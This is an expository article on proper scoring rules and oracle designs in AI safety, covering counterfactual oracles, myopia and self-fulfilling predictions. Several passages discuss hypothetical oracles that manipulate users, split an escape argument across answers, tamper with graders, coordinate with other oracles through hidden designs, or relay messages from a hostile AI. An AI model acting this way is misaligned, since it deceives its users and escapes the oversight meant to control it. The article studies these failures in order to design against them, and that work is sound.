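# Proper scoring rules in honest-oracle proposals and their reliance on myopia

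## What a proper scoring rule guarantees, and on what conditions

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines how one might use and control such a system. The paper starts from the worry that a machine much more intelligent than people would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. Restricting the machine to answering questions seemed a way to limit that power, though the paper argues that even this narrow design raises considerable difficulties.

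One difficulty is that an oracle acts on the world by answering. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) argues that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers, and that a very intelligent oracle might be good at it. Users would struggle to notice, because they consult the oracle for predictions better than their own and so usually cannot check a forecast before acting on it. This explains the interest in honesty, which here means only that the oracle reports the probability it believes. An honest oracle can still be mistaken, and people can still misuse a true answer, but without this honesty users have little reason to rely on what the oracle reports.

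Several designs try to obtain honesty by giving the oracle a numerical reward for each forecast. They calculate the reward with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which the honest forecast has the highest expected reward. The proof takes a line or two of algebra, but it assumes that the forecaster cares only about its score on the present question and that its report has no influence on the outcome that decides the score. An AI system might not meet these conditions, which a human weather forecaster meets almost without trying.

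### From weather forecasts to a general theory

A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is never plainly right or wrong, so it is hard to grade. When Brier (1950) addressed the problem at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, forecast grading had been controversial for more than half a century, and meteorologists still could not agree on a scale of goodness. A poorly chosen scale can also give forecasters better marks for reporting a probability other than the one they believe. Brier proposed scoring forecasts by their squared error, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him with being the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

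I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score two years later in "Rational Decisions", which Lindley (1992) introduced in the collection *Breakthroughs in Statistics*. In 1956 John McCarthy described every proper rule for a finite set of outcomes. Leonard Savage's "Elicitation of personal probabilities and expectations" (1971) made such rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. The modern reference, "Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation" (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), extended the description to outcomes of any kind. Later papers on AI oracles usually cite the journal version (Gneiting and Raftery, 2007).

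The origin of the concept is slightly unclear. Waghmare and Ziegel credit McCarthy with the first clear statement of it, while Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea back at least to Good, and the word "proper" to a 1968 article by Winkler and Murphy. Proper scoring rules are in everyday use. Of the two best-known public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open grades its members by the Brier score and Metaculus by the logarithmic score.

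### The definition and the proof

A forecaster is asked a yes-or-no question. It believes the probability of "yes" is *q* and reports the probability *p*. The outcome *y* is 1 if the answer turns out to be "yes" and 0 if it turns out to be "no". A scoring rule turns *p* and *y* into a number. The forecaster does not know *y* when it reports, so it can only calculate an expected score, weighting the score for "yes" by *q* and the score for "no" by 1 − *q*.

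A rule is *proper* if, whatever *q* may be, no report has a better expected score than *p* = *q*. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. An oracle's designer needs a strictly proper rule, because a rule that is only proper can score other reports as well as honest ones. For example, a constant score, the same for every forecast and every outcome, is proper because honesty does no worse than anything else. The zero-one score, which gives 1 if the outcome with the higher forecast probability occurs and 0 otherwise, is also proper. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 from any report above one half, so reporting 0.51 or 0.99 does as well as reporting 0.7.

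The two rules that matter most for oracles are both strictly proper:

- The Brier score is the squared error, (p − y)², and lower is better.
- The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened: log p if the event happens, log(1 − p) if it does not. Higher is better.

Waghmare and Ziegel treat every score as a penalty, Gneiting and Raftery treat every score as a reward, and both conventions are common. Another version of Brier's formula adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, which for a yes-or-no question gives twice the figure above. Many papers on AI use the *quadratic score*, which is this sum negated and shifted by a constant so that higher is better. These differences don't affect which report is best. Multiplying a score by a positive number, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change how the reports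 rank.

The proof for the Brier score consists of writing out the expected loss and rearranging it:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term depends only on the forecaster's belief, so the report cannot change it. The remaining term, (p − q)², is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise, so the honest report is uniquely best for every possible belief. For the logarithmic score, the slope of the expected score with respect to the report is (q − p) / (p(1 − p)). This is positive when *p* is below *q* and negative when *p* is above *q*, so the expected score peaks at *p* = *q*.

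Suppose the forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7. The table gives the expected score for four different reports, using natural logarithms. For comparison, it includes the *linear score*, a rule that is not proper, which equals the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Report | Expected Brier loss (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) | Expected linear score (higher is better) |
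|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.21 | −0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.765 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.70 |

Under both proper rules, the honest report has the best expected score. The linear score rewards forecasters for putting probability on the true outcome, but it leads them to claim certainty. Gneiting and Raftery show the same failure for forecasts of continuous quantities. The two proper rules also differ in how heavily they penalize a given dishonest report. Brier's rule penalizes reports of 0.5 and 0.9 equally, since both are 0.2 away from the belief of 0.7. The logarithmic score penalizes the overconfident report more and gives a false claim of certainty an infinite penalty.

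The loss that developers use to train large language models is the negative of the logarithmic score, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A model in pretraining assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next in a text, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that does come next. So the standard training objective is a strictly proper scoring rule. Statisticians have used the same score for much longer in the method of maximum likelihood, which chooses the candidate distribution that gives the observed data the best logarithmic score. In both uses, propriety determines where the minimum of the loss lies, but it doesn't determine whether a network trained on that loss goes on to *pursue* good scores.

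### The curve behind every proper rule

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and McCarthy, Savage and then Gneiting and Raftery showed that they all have one shape. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes *q*, with the sign chosen so that higher is better. A rule is proper, leaving aside some technicalities about infinite scores, exactly when G is a convex function (one whose graph sags like a hanging chain) and the payments are

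- G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the event happens,
- G(p) − pG′(p) if it does not,

where G′(p) is the slope of the graph at *p*. For strict propriety the graph must have no straight stretches.

The formula is easier to understand as a picture, with the curve drawn over the interval from 0 to 1. A report of *p* selects the tangent to the curve at *p*. The tangent's height at 1 is the payment if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the payment if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* expects to receive the tangent's height at *q*. Because the curve sags, it lies above each tangent except at the point where they touch. So the tangent at *q* gives the forecaster the highest expected payment, and an honest report selects it.

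For the Brier score with its sign reversed, G(q) is −q(1 − q), a bowl-shaped curve that is zero at both ends and reaches its minimum of −0.25 in the middle. At a belief of 0.7, the curve is at −0.21 and the tangent drawn at 0.9 is at −0.25. The gap of 0.04 is the expected score lost by the dishonest report in the table. For the logarithmic score, G is q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q), the negative of Shannon's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The gap between curve and tangent is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another. The zero-one score has a V-shaped curve with straight arms, so a whole range of reports gets the same expected score.

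The shape of the curves also matters for oracles. Both are highest at the ends, so an honest forecaster expects a better score on questions whose answers are nearly certain. This is often welcome, because the curves' convexity rewards research. Suppose a forecaster at 0.7 could look at one more piece of evidence that would move its belief to 0.95 with probability two thirds and to 0.2 with probability one third. (The two possibilities average to 0.7, as they should.) Looking would lower its expected Brier loss from 0.21 to 0.085.

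Now suppose that the forecaster could make the event's probability 0.95. It could then honestly report 0.95 and expect a loss of only 0.0475. The rule rewards making the world more predictable just as it rewards knowing more about it. Propriety determines which report is best for a given *q*, but not what the forecaster would do if it could partly control *q*.

### What the proof takes for granted

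The algebra above held *q* fixed while *p* varied, which assumes that the outcome does not depend on the report. This assumption can go unnoticed in weather forecasting, because a forecast does not affect whether it rains. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes the classical theory as a way of eliciting honest predictions about an event that the principal, the person who asks and pays, cannot influence. With an oracle, the principal very often can influence the event. People ask an oracle whether a product will sell or a treatment will work because they intend to act on the answer, and their action then helps determine the outcome.

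The proof also assumes that the forecaster tries to maximise its expected value of this one score and has no other interest in what it reports. Some departures from this are minor. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, notes that the standard result holds for risk-neutral forecasters and that economists know how to correct the payments for other attitudes to risk. An outside interest in the report is more serious, because the penalty for a small lie is tiny. Under the Brier score, a report that is off by 0.01 lowers the expected score by only 0.0001. If a forecaster with belief q also gains an amount *b* for each unit by which it raises its report p, it maximises −(p − q)² + bp. Its best report is then q + b/2, unless that runs past the end of the scale, so even a very small outside interest shifts the report in proportion to its size. With *b* at 0.1 and a belief of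 0.7, the forecaster reports 0.75.

A designer can shrink this drift by scaling up the score, since a score a hundred times larger leaves a hundredth of the distortion. This doesn't help if the outside interest is the score on a later question graded by the same rule, because scaling up every score increases the incentive to misreport and the penalty for it by the same factor. Nor does it help if the distortion arises because the report changes the outcome, since the forecaster is still maximising the same quantity multiplied by a constant.

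A third assumption is that whoever grades the forecast records the outcome correctly, because a scoring rule elicits a belief about what the grader will record. Suppose the forecaster believes 0.7 and knows that the grader enters the wrong outcome one time in ten. The chance of a recorded "yes" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66, so reporting 0.66 gives the highest expected score. A known error rate like this is easy to correct for, but a forecaster that can tamper with the record is one of the cases in which the forecaster's report or other actions influence the outcome used for scoring.

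Calling a report honest or dishonest also presupposes that the forecaster has a belief for the report to match. Hardly anyone would question this for a human weather forecaster, but it is a real assumption for a neural network. Oesterheld and colleagues explicitly assume that one can ascribe definite beliefs to the AI model, and the idea of an honest oracle seems to need this assumption.

### Two conditions, neither of which implies the other

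Two of these assumptions cause most of the difficulty in oracle design. One is *episodic myopia*, meaning that the predictor optimizes only its score on the present question. The other is that the report has no influence on the scored outcome. Either can hold without the other, though they are easy to confuse because both rule out a forecaster that exploits the effects of its own reports.

A system can be myopic without meeting the second condition. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Suppose this is the only question the system ever answers, so it has no later score to optimize. The true probability of a run is still a function f(p) of the published forecast p. This is *performative prediction*, in which the prediction changes the probability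 of what it predicts.

In such a setting an honest report has to be a *fixed point*, also called a self-fulfilling or self-confirming prediction. This is a report *p* with f(p) = p, so it equals the true probability once it is published. In the bank example the function has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. All three would be accurate if published, but the expected Brier loss is 0.24 at the middle one and 0.09 at the other two. Even a system that maximizes only today's score therefore has an incentive to choose a report that makes a run very likely or very unlikely over one that leaves the outcome uncertain. It may also have an incentive to report something other than a fixed point, because Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the report with the highest expected score is in general not a fixed point.

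Ban gives the opposite case, in which nobody can influence the outcome but the forecaster looks ahead. The public wants to know a number *x*, which will be announced on Wednesday. Each private or public signal about *x* is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount, so one signal does not reveal *x*, but anyone who has seen two different signals can average them to get *x* exactly. An expert receives a signal on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, and the expert receives another on Tuesday. A prediction market pays each forecast its score under a proper scoring rule, minus the score of the forecast it replaces, so being the first to name *x* pays well.

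If the expert reports truthfully on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that Monday's signal will differ from the one reported and the market will learn *x* before the expert can speak again. If the expert stays silent, by Tuesday the expert will have three signals and everyone else only one. There is a 75% chance that the three are not all alike, in which case only the expert can name *x*. An expert who told the truth on Sunday has only a 25% chance of being the first to name it. So under the logarithmic score and nearly every other, the expert should stay silent or mislead, even though the rule is proper and the expert cannot affect the outcome.

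Ban's more general results suggest that the problem is not confined to this set-up, in which the signals fit together neatly. When two forecasters take turns, one of them speaking both first and last, and their signals follow a joint normal distribution, the logarithmic score keeps the first speaker truthful only if the signals are not too strongly correlated, and the quadratic score never does. Ban favours discounting forecasts by when they arrive, so that a forecaster earns more by being truthful early than by holding out for a larger gain later. This restores prompt and truthful reporting in these settings unless the correlation is perfect. It changes the payments and lets the forecaster go on looking ahead, whereas most oracle proposals try to make or keep the predictor myopic.

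A designer can also meet the second condition in more than one way. One is to prevent the report from affecting the outcome, as Armstrong and O'Rorke do with an oracle that is scored only when a random event has hidden its answer from everyone. Another is to let the report affect the outcome but try to build a *consequence-blind* predictor, which chooses its report without regard to any effect the report has, including its effect on the predicted outcome. Consequence-blindness is a stronger property than episodic myopia. The newspaper's system was perfectly myopic and still had a motive to steer depositors, which a consequence-blind system would lack.

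A consequence-blind system's forecast can still be inaccurate once it is published. In the example, if the system put the chance of a run at 30% and the newspaper printed that figure, the chance would move to about 25%. The forecast would be somewhat too high, even though it was not chosen to influence the depositors.

Writers on AI safety have used "myopia" both for a predictor that ignores later questions and for one that ignores all effects of its report. The older economic usage is also ambiguous. Ban calls an agent myopic if it ignores the longer-term effects of its prediction, which is clear when predictions cannot affect the outcome. In the bank run, however, "longer-term effects" could include the run itself or only what comes after it. From here on, "myopia" without qualification means the first property, episodic myopia, and the second is called consequence-blindness.

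## The counterfactual oracle, scored only on answers nobody reads

If a forecaster is scored only when nobody has seen its forecast, it can't raise its score by using the forecast to change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rorke based their main oracle design on this idea. Occasionally, a random event hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores the answer against what happened. Otherwise, people read the answer, and the oracle gets zero whatever it reported. Armstrong and O'Rorke call this a *counterfactual oracle* because its answers describe what would have happened if nobody had read them.

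### The worst case and the erasure event

The paper assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that some answer available to it would convince its user to release it, after which it would receive the largest possible reward. It makes these worst-case assumptions instead of estimating how intelligent or persuasive an oracle might become, because a design that is safe under them should stay safe however capable the oracle is. The first version of the paper presents the problem as a cryptography puzzle. Alice, the user, wants an answer from the oracle, while Eve, an eavesdropper, sees everything Alice sees and is waiting for a secret key whose length Alice doesn't know. The key represents the convincing argument, and Eve can represent Alice herself after hearing it.

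An episode, meaning one round of question, answer and reward, goes like this:

1. Alice asks about a number F that the world will settle later, such as a company's profit next year. For a yes-or-no question, F is 1 or 0.
2. The oracle produces a report *o*, which stays inside the box for the moment.
3. A random event E, the *erasure*, either happens or doesn't. Its probability, ε, is small.
4. If E doesn't happen, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the episode ends. Only then does Alice read *o*.
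5. If E happens, *o* never leaves the box. An automatic system waits for F, takes its value from a source that Alice specified in advance, and pays S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.

In one line, the reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), where I_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise.

The order of events in step 4 matters because if Alice read the answer while the oracle was still waiting for its reward, the oracle could increase that reward with a convincing argument. Instead, she reads it only after the oracle can no longer earn a reward. In an erasure, the oracle can earn a reward, but nobody reads its answer.

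### Why the best report is the unread expectation

Proper scoring rules work for numbers as well as for probabilities: the expected score is highest when the report equals the forecaster's expectation of F. Under the erasure scheme, a report *o* earns on average

ε × (the expected value of S(F, o), given E).

The factor ε is the same for every report, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The oracle should therefore report its expectation of F given that the erasure has happened. Nobody reads *o* in an erasure, so this expectation doesn't depend on *o*, as it did in the bank run. That means E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every *o*, and the best report is o = E(F | E).

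Under squared error, the expected reward is −ε((o − m)² + v), where *m* and *v* are the expectation and variance of F in the erased case. The AI system in the newspaper example could gain by shrinking *v*. The counterfactual oracle can't influence *v* or *m* through its report, so it can gain only by bringing *o* closer to *m*.

This result depends on E being random. If erasures came from power cuts, and power cuts also hurt the company, then E(F | E) would be the company's expected profit during power cuts. The oracle must also be unable to cause an erasure.

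A small ε also shrinks the penalty for misreporting. An outside gain of *b* per unit of the report shifts the report by b/2 under the plain Brier score, but by b/(2ε) here. With ε at 0.01, an outside gain of only 0.001 per unit moves the report by 0.05. Multiplying the score by 1/ε restores the original penalty, but has the same limits as any other scaling of the score.

The scheme also restricts what Alice can ask. She has to define F completely, because the automatic system must measure it without her. Armstrong and O'Rorke say she could supply the value herself, though judging the outcome dispassionately would take great discipline. The answer can be any length, however, and one episode can contain many questions. In that case, a single erasure hides all the answers, and the oracle receives the sum of the scores.

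### The experiment with 26 companies

The paper tests the idea in a small simulation of 26 companies, one for each letter of the alphabet. Expected profit falls by 1 from each letter to the next, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added. The oracle is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, which forecasts the profit of a randomly chosen company. The company earns its base profit if an erasure hides the forecast, or 70% of its base profit plus 60% of the forecast if people read it. The network learns only from the erased episodes.

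Take a company with a base profit of 6. The honest counterfactual answer is 6. Once people have read that answer, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6, or 7.8, so the forecast turns out too low. For a published forecast *p* to come true, it would have to satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives 10.5. A predictor scored on published forecasts would have reason to report 10.5 and thereby raise the company's profit by three quarters. The counterfactual oracle reports 6. (The first version of the paper remarks that a published forecast can never be right unless the profit is zero. That holds for an oracle that reports the base profit, but a report of 10.5 would be right.)

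The paper plots two error curves as the number of erased episodes grows. One shows the squared error in erased episodes, where the network's forecast is compared with the base profit, and it falls with training. The other shows the squared error when people read the forecast. This second curve starts lower because the profit moves part of the way towards any published number. An untrained network that forecasts 0 for a company with a base profit of 20 misses by 20 if nobody reads the forecast but only by 14 if people do. Later the second curve levels off above zero. A perfectly trained network reports the base profit, but the company earns 1.3 times that amount, so the published forecast misses by 1.8 for a base of 6 and by 6 for a base of 20. More training can't close this gap, because the network is scored only against the base profit, which it already predicts correctly.

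So a learner that gets feedback only from unread forecasts does learn to predict what happens when nobody reads them. The simulation provides little evidence about manipulation, though. Its network outputs a single number and cannot plan, so it could not have attempted the escape that the design is meant to make pointless.

### Where the paper assumes myopia

Erasure removes the link between a report and the outcome that decides its score, but it doesn't restrain an oracle that looks beyond the present episode. A reader of *Oracle paper*, the forum post in which Armstrong announced the work, said that such an oracle would answer every question with the escape argument. Because erasures are rare, Alice would soon read it, and the oracle would collect its maximum reward.

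Armstrong replied that the paper assumes an episodic reward, so an oracle maximising it does not optimise for the long term. The reader asked whether this assumed that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong answered that "we hand the Oracle its utility", so designers can in theory make it episodic, and can train the oracle episodically if it needs training. This reply is fair if designers specify the oracle's goal directly, but weaker for a neural network, where designers choose the reward and training determines what the network pursues.

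Armstrong and O'Rorke list this assumption among the premises of their model. Each episode has a single response, and the oracle wants only that episode's reward. The assumption's role is easier to see in their other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, which has no erasures. People read every answer and later reward the oracle according to what happens. For safety, the oracle must pick its answer from a list so short that no choice could carry a dangerous message. Alice might offer a list of companies and reward the oracle according to how well its chosen company's shares rank at the end of the year. Since the answer can affect the outcome, the paper recommends questions for which publishing the answer makes little difference.

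The escape argument is too long for one short answer, but an oracle that cared about its total reward could spread it across answers in several episodes. The paper relies on episodic reward to rule this out.

Even then, two oracles can get around the limit if their episodes overlap. Suppose the key is six bits long and Alice faces a hundred doors, one of which hides a prize. She asks one oracle for the first digit of the door's number and another for the second. Each oracle has ten possible answers, which can convey a little over three bits, so the two can send the key together but not alone. Alice needs both digits before she can open a door and reward either oracle, so both are still waiting for their rewards when Eve receives the second half of the key. The oracles don't need to communicate with each other. The second completes the key because half of it has already been sent, and the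 first sends its half because it expects the second to do this.

The remedy is to finish one episode before starting the next. If the building had ten doors with ten more behind each, and a sign behind the correct first door, Alice could check and reward the first answer before asking for the second. According to the paper's conclusion, both designs allow safe answers to many questions "as long as the tasks remain episodic" and the user takes certain precautions with multiple oracles.

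### Erasure as a way of training

The original design gives the oracle a reward to maximise, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked whether it needed one. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that a plain sequence predictor would do. It forecasts the next observation from the earlier ones. Whenever an erasure hides its forecast, a special symbol *e* is added to the record, so the predictor can learn what tends to follow *e*. It is then asked for its best forecast of the next observation as if *e* had just occurred, whether or not it has.

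Armstrong considers this easier to interpret than ordinary prediction, because the forecast means "this is what you would have observed had you not seen the forecast", which is not a circular definition. An ordinary predictor whose forecasts people read has to search for a self-confirming forecast, and nobody can tell in advance where that will lie. One can also run the predictor with and without the assumption of erasure and compare the results. For the company with a base profit of 6, the forecast would be 6 with the assumption and 10.5 without it, and the difference roughly indicates how much a published forecast could move the outcome. This comparison requires computing the self-confirming forecast, which is best left unpublished.

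Dai (2019) took the translation into machine learning further in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, which treats an erasure as the selection of the current episode for training. After the model answers, a random draw determines whether the episode will be used for training. If it will, the model's answer stays hidden while the world or a person independently produces the correct answer, and a simple program measures the distance between the two. Training continues for as long as the system is in use, so the model can adjust when the world changes.

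As Dai notes, Christiano had described the same arrangement under the name *counterfactual oversight*, in which the model tries to give the answer that a human overseer would have rated highly. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* presents it as a small change to ordinary practice. Developers normally label some data, train a model and deploy it, and the model may then meet cases unlike those it trained on. Under counterfactual oversight, they label a random subset of the cases that arise in actual use, chosen after the model has answered. If the model can't predict the choice, it can't treat training cases differently from the rest. Christiano calls this a formal guarantee that training data and test data don't noticeably differ, and concludes that a model that behaves well on training data must also behave well on test data.

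The guarantee covers only the model's answers, not what people do with them. Nobody reads the answer in a training case, so training can't detect or penalise the harm an answer would cause if read. The design removes the oracle's incentive to look for harmful answers, but the oracle could still produce one by accident.

Dai also thought the original paper's description of its designs as "both safe and useful" was wrong or misleading. He listed several problems. If the oracle expects a hostile government or AI system to gain control of the data that decides its score, its best report is whatever that party will reward. A model that can only approximate human behaviour might do so in an unsafe way. Training might also produce a model that pursues something other than the score on the current episode.

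Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, questioned in reply whether the grading was really independent of the oracle. A physical machine computes the loss, and a capable enough system might tamper with that machine. Dai first answered that storing the output in memory and applying a simple distance measure must at least make tampering much harder. When he worked through the case, he found it more awkward than he had thought. A system that minimises the *computed* loss could gain by hacking the grader. One that minimises the *actual* distance between its answer and the correct one would gain nothing from that, but it could still gain by breaking out and changing the correct answer. Designers need a system that minimises the distance while acting as though it had no influence on the correct answer, even if it does. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wondered whether training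 could produce one. His description is close to consequence-blindness, which erasure was supposed to make unnecessary.

Learning is also slow. Rubi and Johannes, writing on oracle safety as part of the SERI MATS research programme, object that the procedure can be expensive and time-consuming and gives up opportunities to learn. If one episode in a hundred ends in erasure, a thousand training examples require a hundred thousand questions. Christiano's post suggests a partial answer. When people have to label the data by hand, they can label only a small fraction anyway, and choosing that fraction at random adds little work. This helps only where labels are the bottleneck. Share prices and the weather need no hand labelling, so a designer would be discarding 99 usable outcomes in every hundred.

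### Answers about a world that nobody lives in

A counterfactual oracle's answer is accurate about a world in which nobody read it, but the person using the answer has read it. This can be exactly what someone needs when asking whether a dam will burst, because they want to know what will happen without a warning so that they can prevent it. The answer is nearly useless to an investor who reads that the company will earn 6 when it will actually earn 7.8, unless the investor knows how the market reacts to forecasts. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, goes further and denies that influence is the problem, since people consult an oracle in order to be informed and hence influenced by it. He sees the problem as one of agency, because there may be several fixed points and something has to pick one.

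Armstrong conceded the limitation in a 2019 forum post titled *Contest*, which offered $1,000 in prizes for safe and useful questions to put to either type of oracle. He wrote that a counterfactual oracle's answer might not mean anything real to its users, because it is about another world. His example shows one way around this. A funder has a million proposals for research on AI safety and wants to know which to support. The funder commits to a plan in case the oracle's answer is erased. It will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year, and compare the results. It then asks the oracle which team it expects to beat a random rival most consistently. The answer is about a world where the funder had no advice, but a team that would do well there will probably do well here too.

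In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, Armstrong noted that most of the good entries asked what people would have achieved had they done the work themselves. He awarded the $350 prize for the counterfactual oracle to Wei Dai. One entry asks the oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, over some future period. If an erasure hides the prediction, researchers write their posts as usual and a program measures how similar the predicted posts are to the real ones. If there is no erasure, researchers read the predicted posts early, and these are roughly what they would have written anyway.

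Another entrant proposed asking for a letter from the future. The user promises that, if the oracle's answer is erased, they will watch events for a week and then write the most useful message they can to their earlier self. The oracle's task is to predict that message. The entrant also warned that if a hostile AI system took over during the week after an erasure, it would write the message, and an honest oracle would deliver it to people in the world where the takeover had not happened. If people linked several oracles in a chain, such a message could come from much further in the future. To prevent this, the entrant and another participant agreed that after an answer looking N days ahead is erased, nobody should use an oracle for N days. A hostile system could still send a message back N days, though a participant pointed out that it would have to spend some effort in its own world to influence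 another.

In this scenario the oracle is myopic and truthful, and its report doesn't affect the outcome that determines its score. The scoring rule works as intended, but the user still receives a message written by an enemy. Because the oracle honestly reports what would have happened, its report is unsafe if that outcome would have been unsafe.

### Asking again, and asking elsewhere

The derivation depended on nobody having a forecast to act on when the erasure happens. Alice can break that condition by asking the same question again, which she will naturally want to do after losing the first answer. She will probably get to read the second answer, and the automatic system then scores the first answer against an outcome that the second has influenced.

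In the company simulation, the design would fail completely if Alice always asked again after an erasure. Suppose the network gives the same report *p* each time. She eventually reads *p*, the company earns 4.2 + 0.6p, and the network learns from that figure. Training settles only where p = 4.2 + 0.6p, at the self-confirming forecast of 10.5. If she asks again after half of the erasures, the network settles at about 7.3. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore tell her to wait until the question has resolved and the oracle has received its reward. They call this crucial because her behaviour in the rare erased cases determines what the oracle reports in all the others.

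One commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested relaxing the rule by having the oracle assume that nobody will read any of its future answers either. Armstrong was doubtful, because if Alice might ask *n* times, the oracle would be describing a world in which *n* erasures happened in a row, which has probability εⁿ. For three questions and an ε of 0.01, that is one chance in a million, and Alice in that world would be frustrated and behaving oddly. He preferred to make ε smaller so that she would rarely have to wait. But a smaller ε also means fewer training examples, so the oracle would learn more slowly.

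Patience may not be enough. Rubi and Johannes expect users to want answers to all their questions, and to rephrase or split up any that go unanswered. They treat this as part of a wider problem, that the answers to different questions are logically connected. In the bank example, if an erasure hid the forecast of a run but the newspaper printed the oracle's forecast of the bank's share price, readers could work out much of the hidden number from the printed one. To keep the training signal clean, an erasure would have to cover the answers to all related questions, and it isn't obvious how far that would extend.

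Questions can also be nested by design. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, entered the contest with a scheme where a person answers each erased question with the oracle's help on smaller sub-questions, and the oracle is scored on how well it matches the person's answer. A participant worried that the oracle might shape its answers to the sub-questions to make the main answer easier to predict. Christiano replied that an oracle that maximises its payoff on each question separately has no reason to do that, and that one with broader concerns is a problem anyway, since it could just as well use question 1 to get itself an easier question 2. His defence of the scheme relies entirely on episodic myopia.

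The same failure occurs between separate oracles, and no single user can prevent it. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but that people will read the other's. In the company example, if one oracle reports 6, the other should report 7.8, because that is what the company will earn when people have read the 6. The best response to 7.8 is 8.88, the best response to that is about 9.53, and the reports converge to 10.5. This is the forecast that the design was meant to avoid, and the oracles reach it even though each is scored only on its own unread answers. In a case with several fixed points, such as the bank run, nothing in either design controls which one the pair will reach.

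A commenter on Dai's post attributed the same problem to separate random draws. When an erasure hides one group's forecast, everyone can still read the others, so each oracle learns from outcomes that the other forecasts have influenced. If a single draw hid every oracle's forecast at once, each would again learn about a world without forecasts, and in the example both would report 6. But all the owners would have to agree to this, including rivals with money at stake.

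Rubi and Johannes consider having the oracle imagine some other world instead. In a world where the oracle doesn't exist, people who want an answer will probably build another one, and the regress starts over. The regress stops in a world where nobody can build an oracle, but that world may be too unlike ours to be informative, and designers can't arrange random training episodes in it. They also suggest imagining that a much simpler predictor's forecast replaces the oracle's. If the simple predictor always predicted 5, the oracle would report what happens when people read a 5, which for our company is 7.2. That report is unique and happens to be closer to the eventual profit than the original answer of 6, but somebody has to choose the simple predictor, and the choice affects every answer.

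### Cooperation without communication

Oracles may also influence one another without reading anything. A commenter on *Oracle paper* described an oracle that reasons from its own choice to the likely choices of similar systems. It concludes that if it gives an escape argument, other oracles in the same position probably gave one earlier. One of them may therefore already be free, and may free this oracle before its episode ends. The oracle's choice is only evidence of what the others did, and doesn't cause any of this. Episodic myopia doesn't rule out this reasoning, because the oracle is still seeking only the present episode's reward.

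Two counterfactual oracles could cooperate on the same basis. Each hides in its answer the design for an AI system that will make the *other* oracle's forecast come true. When an erasure keeps people from reading the first oracle's answer, they will usually still read the second's and build the system, which gives the first oracle a perfect score. The first oracle gives up almost nothing in return, because its own hidden design takes effect only when people read its answer, and its reward is then already zero. The oracles don't need to communicate beforehand, as long as each believes that the other reasons as it does.

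An oracle that considers only what its report *causes* would refuse the bargain, because its own message brings it no benefit. Rubi and Johannes regard blindness to both kinds of influence as the ideal for safety, but they doubt that it would arise by default and know of no training method that makes it more likely. One oracle's refusal isn't full protection either, because if it is certain that the other will send its design regardless, its best forecast, on purely causal grounds, is one that fits the world that design will create. A shared erasure would remove the benefit for both oracles, since nobody would read either one's message in the cases where the other is scored. The erasure would have to cover every oracle whose message might be read before the episode ends, including any that the designer doesn't know about.

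## Predict-O-Matic and the predictor that cares about later questions

Armstrong and O'Rorke listed episodic reward as one of their model's premises. In the autumn of 2019, the alignment researcher Abram Demski and others treated it as a property that someone would have to build into a predictor, and debated exactly what it was in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Demski wrote most of the posts, and the best known is a story.

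### The parable

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a company building a machine to predict everything. An intern objects that a forecaster everyone consults influences what it forecasts. If it forecasts that stocks will rise, they will rise. Several different forecasts might each come true if published, so the machine needs a way to choose between them. The founder doesn't want to build value judgements into the product and decides that it will give whichever answer has the lowest expected error. The intern realises that following this rule also means choosing between futures, and that the most predictable future may be a very bad one.

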